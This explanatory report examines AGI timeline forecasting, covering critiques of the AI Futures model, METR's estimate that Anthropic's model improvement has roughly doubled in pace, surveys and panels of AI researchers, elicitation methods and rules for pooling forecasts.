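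The group has to judge several inputs, including the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, how much a shortage of experiment compute slows research, how good AI's research taste will be at that point, and how fast that taste will improve. The model also assumes that training data improve in proportion to algorithms, and the group says its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough.

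The forecasters also adjust the model's results. In the December 2025 version, Eli Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of data. But he expected faster progress after that than the model did. He raised its 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production. Daniel Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model's later dates.

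### titotal's critique of the earlier model

The group had published an earlier model alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025, with median dates of 2027 to 2028 for full automation of coding. Two months later, a physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the model at length.

titotal mainly criticised a curve that the model used in many of its simulations, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that happens after 45 months, whether AI can currently do tasks of fifteen minutes or of one second. The forecast therefore depended much less on current AI abilities than readers probably assumed. titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's past data badly when extended backwards, and that a graph the group had publicised didn't match the model.

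Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he kept the accelerating curve. The group argues that the horizon must eventually become infinite. That is a fair reason to use some accelerating curve, but it doesn't support choosing 10% over 2% or 20%, and this choice largely determines the forecast date.

The December 2025 model moved the median date for full coding automation three to five years later. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, this was mostly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation. New data on AI's abilities had a smaller effect.

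### Limits on parallel work and on compute

Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that limits on parallel work would delay a runaway. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, but some steps have to wait for others, as when a team needs the result of one training run before it can design the next. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence at its present speed, no number of copies can make research more than ten times as fast. Similarly, if the exponent λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in AI researchers makes research only ten times as fast. These limits don't rule out a runaway, since AI can also become faster or choose better experiments.

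*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) considers the case in which compute is the only research input that matters. It assumes that an AI model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithmic progress follows the equation above, with W equal to the compute used for experiments. Because the paper's model leaves out both human and AI labour, it excludes a software-only singularity by assumption.

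They then add two observations. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon grew at a steady rate, and so did the compute that developers spent on research and training. If experiments and training each take a fixed share of that compute, it follows that

**growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute**

where c is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too, because less compute means both smaller training runs and fewer new algorithms.

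To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose methods hardly vary. The equation implies that a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. They don't consider the test decisive because it covered only two families.

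The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which grows close to the past trend until about 2028 and then more slowly. If the past trend continued, AI would have a 50% chance of completing a one-month task in 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI would have made a smaller share of the progress they require before growth slows.

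The toy model shows the same pattern. If effective compute takes twice as long to grow tenfold after the first two years, the 10th percentile stays at 1.9 years, but the median rises from 5.4 to 8.8 years and the 90th percentile from 8.9 to 15.7. Chip supply in the 2030s therefore matters mainly to forecasters who expect AGI later rather than very soon.

The equation fits events since 2025 badly. In the study's data, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon both grew about 3.3-fold a year. By November 2026, the horizon of the best public models was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The equation implies that research compute should have grown about as fast, but Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI show growth of only about fourfold a year. Perhaps reinforcement learning raised c, so that each operation now produces more progress. Or perhaps AI labour has begun to matter,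 contrary to the study's assumption.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on AI labour comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

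METR also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR didn't try the unreleased models itself or ask to, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

The public part of the analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR dated models by when most employees could use them, which removed the effect of the delay before release, and compared the rate of improvement before and after October 2025. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, gives the rates as about 15 points a year before and about 29 after. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

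That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. From all the evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a ratio near 1.3 or 3.

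In the toy model with 3-fold algorithmic progress, permanently doubling the overall pace would halve the median, from 5.4 years to 2.7. The median would be 4.2 years at 1.3 times the old pace and 1.8 years at 3 times.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest. Another said AI let people try ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that this might change.

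Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. If its normal pace was 18 points a year instead of 15, then 29 points is a 1.6-fold acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The acceleration could also have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Claude Mythos and ordinary progress otherwise. The newer internal models are evidence against this, and they raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

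Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. Those are the most important inputs to a feedback model. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

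There are some reasons to trust that judgement anyway. METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed awkward facts, including that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also published unwelcome findings on the same day. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, according to Brinsa, had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

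### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Doubling the rate of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to the increase in research labour. Training compute accounts for part of overall progress and hasn't accelerated, so algorithmic progress must have become 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (In the toy model, the figure is 3.3 times if algorithmic progress started at 3-fold a year, or 2.8 times if it started at 6-fold.) Algorithmic progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, it must have increased by the square of the speed-up. Cotra's estimate is about 4 to 9 times after she allows for a smaller contribution from AI. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate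 to about 10 times.

A labour uplift of 10 means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of about 12 in informal polls, voting with emoji reactions. Cotra finds the match striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Experiments give lower numbers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The uplift over working without AI is presumably larger, since both groups used AI. But this was a small pilot on a task with an easily measured result, which is where AI helps most.

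Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's conclusions and then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. A company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. If Anthropic's experiment compute were twice what its past trend implies, then under a model by Ryan Greenblatt, overall progress would be 1.24 times the usual with no help from AI. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after allowing for such an increase.

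For forecasting, it matters whether the acceleration came from AI labour or from moving chips to experiments, even if one could argue that AI caused the move by giving Anthropic the reason for it. A company will eventually run out of compute to shift into experiments, while AI labour may continue to improve.

Tadepalli also doubts the size of the reported uplift. Under Greenblatt's model, a company whose researchers work 7 times as fast with AI would rather lose 98% of them, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers similar questions, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. That implies an uplift of only about 1.3. This figure excludes any uplift GPT-5.2 already provided, and OpenAI's uplift may differ from Anthropic's, but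 neither point seems likely to explain the gap between 1.3 and 7.

The table shows the speed-up due to AI under different readings. Each figure is 1 plus AI's share of the increase in pace.

| Overall pace compared with the past | If AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

### The revision of November 2026

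Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They took METR's findings to imply that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, close to the 1.72 in the table. The version of their model published less than three months earlier had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

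They kept the model and its parameter ranges as they were, and discarded every simulation that didn't match the 1.7. In the simulations that remained, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They also made several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matching simulations only | February 2027 |
| Research taste, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
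| Coding uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

Research taste has two dates because one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs and the other does not. For coding uplift, one date assumes that the self-reports are accurate, and the other assumes that all of the speed-up came in the past year.

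All the authors now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028. Before the revision, Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think that progress elsewhere will have to wait for data from other kinds of work. METR's findings don't bear on that disagreement, and the AI Futures Model is roughest there.

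### Is the filtering sound?

Discarding simulations that don't match an observation is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule. It gives the right answer if the observation is reliable and the simulations include something close to the truth, but neither condition is certain here.

The 1.7 is an estimate built on another estimate. METR's range for the overall pace was 1.3 to 3, and its 80% was a guess. Suppose that a speed-up of 1.7 or more had a 4% chance beforehand, as the model implied, and that evidence like METR's is six times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. Then

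P(at least 1.7 | METR's evidence) = (0.04 × 6) ÷ (0.04 × 6 + 0.96 × 1) = **20%**

The factor of six is invented, but it would have to be nearly 100 to raise the answer to 80%. Keeping only the matching simulations treats the answer as 100%. It would be better to keep all the simulations and weight each by how well it fits METR's whole range. Most of the weight would then probably go to speed-ups below 1.7, and the median would be later than February 2027.

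A defender could reply that the model's 4% was too low. If the chance beforehand should have been 20%, the same evidence would raise it to 60%. The defender may well be right, but someone who distrusts the 4% has less reason to trust the dates from the same simulations.

The surprise also counts against the model itself. Suppose a forecaster was 70% confident that the model was broadly right, and that some better model would have given a 20% chance to what METR found:

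P(model broadly right | surprise) = (0.7 × 0.04) ÷ (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.20) ≈ **32%**

The forecaster should then rely mostly on other methods. Filtering can't make this correction because it only selects among simulations of the same model. If part of the acceleration came from a burst of hiring or a one-off shift of chips into experiments, the simulations can't represent that well, so they treat the whole 1.7 as an effect of AI and project it forward.

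The matching simulations can also be compared with evidence the filter didn't use. In the typical one, AI had the research taste of a median researcher at the company by September 2026. But METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions of its own to the central parts of training. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. These findings don't measure taste directly, but they suggest that the filter favours simulations in which AI is better at research than it actually was.

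In one such check, Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The predicted dates moved later, because most of the simulations that matched in November had been speeding up faster than that. Two data points six months apart are weak evidence for a growth rate, but the shift shows how much the result depends on which observations the filter includes.

The filter isn't the only reason to move the forecast earlier. The research-taste extrapolation gives 2027 even if AI never speeds up research any further. But it uses the recent pace of progress, so its date would be later if METR's estimate is too high. The self-reports are a separate source, but they have their own bias and give the latest date. Together, these methods support an earlier forecast, but they don't justify confidence in 2027, let alone in February.

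The group calls its explanation of the model's error highly preliminary, and it did not adopt the February date as its overall forecast. That date will be the first to be tested. If no company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of February 2027, about half of the matching simulations will have been wrong, although a company could reach the milestone some months before outsiders hear of it.

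## Expert judgement and how it is elicited

AGI forecasters use human judgement to set a model's parameters, to adjust the model's output, and to forecast a date without a model.

Cotra chose the weights for her biological anchors partly or wholly by judgement, as Kokotajlo did his five-month doubling time for coding uplift. Readers can test a parameter by changing it and seeing how far the forecast date moves. Some parameters move it a long way, including the assumed acceleration of time horizons, which is partly why Lifland and colleagues looked for other methods.

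Adjustments to a model's result are harder to check. Lifland moved his model's date for the Automated Coder later, partly to allow for unknown mistakes, and nobody can look up how large that allowance should be. A forecaster can also count the same belief twice, by choosing parameters that give a plausible date and then moving the result towards the date that already seemed plausible.

Readers can't see the reasoning behind a direct forecast unless the forecaster writes it down. But a forecaster can consider things that no model includes, and researchers can collect thousands of forecasts in a few weeks. The procedure for collecting them is called elicitation, and its details can change the forecast date by decades.

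### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led four of them, the last in 2024. In October 2025, Grace's *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* described the 2024 results as coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog's list of posts didn't include them in January 2026. The newest published results appear to be those of the October 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues present in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

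For that survey, the team wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. It offered $50 for about a quarter of an hour's work. The survey asked when high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour would become feasible, but put each question to only some of the respondents. The table gives the dates by which the combined forecast reached 50%:

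| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |

In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those fourteen months. AI Impacts had also expanded the survey from two venues to six, but this explains almost none of the change, because researchers from the two original venues gave nearly the same date as the others.

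### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked about dates in two forms. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years (2040) and the second group's after 34 (2057), although someone with a settled view would give the same probabilities over time in either form.

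The fixed-year form also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, perhaps because people treat the numbers in a question as hints about what answer is sensible. The published date of 2047 combines two quite different answers.

The 17-year gap between the forms is larger than the 13-year change from 2022 to 2023. But the team used both forms in both years, so the choice of form can't explain the change. The change between surveys is therefore better evidence than the date from any one survey.

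The 2023 forecasts for tasks and occupations are even further apart, by 69 years. One is for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other is for when they could do the same for every occupation. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation as well.

The survey told respondents to both questions to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the gap between the answers shouldn't come from the time needed for economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues count as part of full automation. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. Respondents to the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers,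 surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases first could easily have led them to give later dates.

The survey also estimated the date less directly. Researchers said how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it, and the team projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. This slightly favours the earlier answer, although one area reaching human level isn't the same as machines doing everything.

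Conditions in a question can also change what a forecast means. The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues, for example, assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". An overall probability has to include the other case:

**P(AGI by t) = P(no slowdown) × P(AGI by t | no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(AGI by t | slowdown)**

Suppose a forecaster's range for the probability that AI will outperform top experts before 2028, if there is no slowdown, has a midpoint of 50%. They give a slowdown a 20% chance and think it would lower the probability to 10%. Using the midpoint, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

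Support for a slowdown is now common among people who build AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose slower and 39% faster. The two questions differ too much to measure how opinion changed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

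Wanting a slowdown doesn't make one likely, though. The employees' statement also says that the tools don't exist yet and that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The condition probably matters less for a forecast about 2027 than for one about the 2030s, because governments could have built the tools by then.

### Panels and tournaments

When a survey recruits new people each time, it is hard to tell whether its results changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with a continuing panel, LEAP, which it launched in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year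 of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

The newest results on AGI come from the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

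These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree on AGI this century. Multiplying each of the experts' figures by 0.8 puts it back:

| Date | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the headline date. The 2057 date is approximate, because the panel's median probability and median date may come from different people. The definition is also slightly unclear, because the main text requires AI to beat the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote requires it to beat "the top human performance".

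In the same wave, respondents forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that experts tended to predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed. Superforecasters now predict earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

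Some of the forecasts were nearly met before the survey closed. Experts expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Answers to a question about agreement can also be misreported. The panel's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each one as the best match for what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that it would happen. But a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 23%, even if they see no chance that most of the panel will. After titotal pointed out the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error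 in the LEAP survey*, the institute corrected its wording. The newer AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, but panellists still have to predict one another's standards as well as the progress of AI.

The institute had earlier tried to settle disagreements through argument. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 researchers who study existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, and later in mixed teams. After months of discussion, the groups' forecasts were little closer. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters.

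The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probabilities were 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The panel's superforecasters now give a little over 40% by 2050. The comparison is loose because the people and definitions differ, but different wording probably doesn't fully explain a doubling in four years.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites the institute's own 2023 finding that people gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events. Those respondents were college graduates rather than AI experts, and the chance of AGI by 2050 is nowhere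 near that small. Still, the 750,000-fold difference suggests that some people have no number in mind until someone asks for one.

### The pilot study with METR

In 2025 METR and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how they would react to hypothetical test results. The main question in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

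Participants then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. METR concluded that this result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. Good scores on METR's existing day-long research tasks would have settled much less, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027.

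The experts' answers are harder to interpret. Suppose acceleration can't happen unless AI succeeds at month-long projects first. The superforecasters' medians then imply that the chance of success at such projects is 8 ÷ 18, or 44%, which is reasonable. The experts' medians imply 20 ÷ 20.5, or 98%, which they surely didn't believe. They may have thought that acceleration could come without success on such projects, or the medians of eight people may not be consistent with each other.

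The two groups still disagreed widely about how acceleration would affect society. The experts gave a median probability above 18% to each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, but superforecasters were split on this, so the groups were partly answering different questions.

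METR calls the evidence only suggestive. With eight experts, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their mind can move it noticeably. Some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and the sample didn't represent AI experts in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless cites these medians, correctly labelled as a pilot, when discussing whether automated research will speed up AI. Its use of such a small study shows how little other research exists on the question.

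### Structured methods

Percentile elicitation turns one person's belief into a probability distribution. The interviewer defines the event precisely, then asks for the dates by which the person sees a 10% and a 90% chance of arrival. The interviewer asks for the median last because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. A bet can check an answer. Someone whose median is 2040 should be indifferent between winning $100 if AGI arrives by 2040 and winning $100 on a coin toss. If they prefer the coin toss, their median should be later. Finally, the interviewer fits a curve to the answers.

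AI Impacts uses a simple version of this without an interviewer. It fits a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with a long tail of later dates, to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averages the curves. The method has two visible problems. For at least one milestone, about 7% of respondents gave a lower probability of reaching it by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible, and the team discarded those answers. A gamma distribution also always reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent "never", and the team entered 100 million years for that answer.

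The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, adds feedback from other experts:

1. Each expert gives an estimate and reasons, anonymously.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the estimates and reasons.
3. The experts revise their estimates in private.
4. The facilitator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much, usually after two to four rounds.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague. However, they may move their estimates towards the middle of the group's range only because it is the middle, which would make the group look more certain without making it better informed.

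The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) combines private estimates with group discussion. Each expert investigates the question alone, then gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the chance that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The group then discusses differences in their estimates and in how they read the question. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically without asking for consensus.

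Because experts choose their own level of confidence, the facilitator has to put their ranges on a common scale. Suppose an expert's best guess for AGI is 2035, with 60% confidence that it will arrive between 2029 and 2047. Multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, gives a rough 90% range from 2026 to 2053.

The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for quantities whose true values the organiser knows and they don't. A calibration score measures how often the truth falls in each part of their ranges, and an information score measures how narrow the ranges are. Then

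**weight = calibration × information**

with a weight of zero for anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do this badly by chance. With 20 questions, the truth should fall outside the 90% range about twice. If it falls outside four times, evenly split between the two ends, the score is 0.62. If it does so ten times, the score is about 0.0001 and the expert loses practically all influence.

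Researchers have often asked experts for percentiles on the date of AGI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closest to the Delphi and IDEA methods, because participants made private forecasts, discussed them and then revised them, but it focused more on risk than on dates. A full IDEA exercise on AGI would take busy people many hours. It would also work less well than usual, because discussion helps most when people can share what they know, and company staff can't share unreleased results.

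The test questions in Cooke's method should resemble the real one, but AGI has never arrived before, and Sarma and colleagues report that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. The METR pilot compared participants' forecasts with their accuracy on general-knowledge questions, which is weak evidence of skill at judging AI. Short-term AI questions are a better match, and LEAP now asks many, but they may not distinguish people who expect AGI early from those who expect it late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025, so weights based on such a test would not narrow the disagreement about AGI.

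### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. If people who expect AGI soon find the subject more interesting, they may be more likely to respond, which would make the survey's median date too early. If they were twice as likely to respond, the true median would be the date that two-thirds of the respondents' answers fall before, instead of half. If they were three times as likely, the fraction would be three-quarters. Because the answers differ by decades, the correction could be large.

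There are good reasons to expect a smaller selection effect. A reply under AI Impacts' announcement of the results called even a twofold or threefold effect implausibly large. The survey invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, but a larger survey isn't necessarily more representative, and Grace gives its response rate as 4%.

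AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and highly cited researchers also took part less often, but neither difference seems to affect the date much. Education in Asia matters more, because people who studied there expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier and were 84% as likely to respond. They made up about 39% of those who answered that question, so a representative sample would have had about 46%. Correcting for this moves the date earlier by roughly 7% of 11 years, which is less than one year.

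These checks can't rule out differences in opinion that don't show up in public records. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested writing to about 4,000 people and paying $100 each. The roughly $139,000 that AI Impacts paid its respondents would cover answers from 35% of those people, which would be half as many answers but probably a better sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that the survey's funding links and the framing of its questions biased it towards alarm. That criticism concerns the answers about risk more than those about dates.

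People also select themselves into AI work. Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon has more reason to make a career of it, so even a perfect survey of AI researchers could give dates that are too early. The problem is worse in open surveys. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, from a survey that anyone could take. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median 17 years later, although they answered in 2023 and had to consider physical tasks too. Self-selection probably has little effect on LEAP's results, because its superforecasters, who earned their title on geopolitical questions, expect AGI three years before its AI experts do.

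AI company staff see models months before the public does, so they know things other forecasters don't, and this advantage may grow. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. But staff also have a stake in the forecasts, because they own shares and early dates help to attract investors and recruits. Working all day on the tasks where AI helps most could also mislead them, as it may have done in the surveys of uplift.

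AI developers' stake in the technology doesn't seem to have distorted their forecasts much so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while experts and superforecasters expected too little progress. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* warned that automated AI research could be close and asked for the means to slow it down, which is hard to explain as product promotion. However, they chose to sign, and colleagues who didn't may expect something different.

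Finally, many experts rely on the same public data. If Epoch AI overestimates the compute behind a model, everyone who uses the figure makes the same mistake, and asking more people doesn't help. Suppose that each of n forecasters has a typical error of σ years, and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

**σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)**

If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 10 years, the average of 100 independent forecasts is typically off by about one year. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about seven years, no better than the average of two independent forecasts. This error could make the dates too early or too late, depending on the data. Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts to 2027 in November 2026, and the biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, so their agreement adds little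 evidence beyond the report itself.

Shared data probably matters less in the large surveys. Most of the researchers who responded to AI Impacts had thought too little about AGI dates to have studied compute trends. Forecasters who do study those trends still reach very different conclusions, so their errors must come largely from how they interpret the data, and errors of interpretation are less likely to be the same for everyone.

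## Combining forecasts

Someone who has collected several forecasts of AGI, from different people or models, may want to combine them into one number. Statisticians have studied many rules for doing this. The rules give similar results when the forecasts are moderate, but very different results when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

### The main rules

Let p₁ to pₙ be n probabilities that AGI arrives by some date. The simplest rule, called linear pooling, averages them:

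**p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n**

Logarithmic pooling works with odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p), so that a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4. It takes the geometric mean of the odds and turns the result back into a probability:

**o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) and p = o ÷ (1 + o)**

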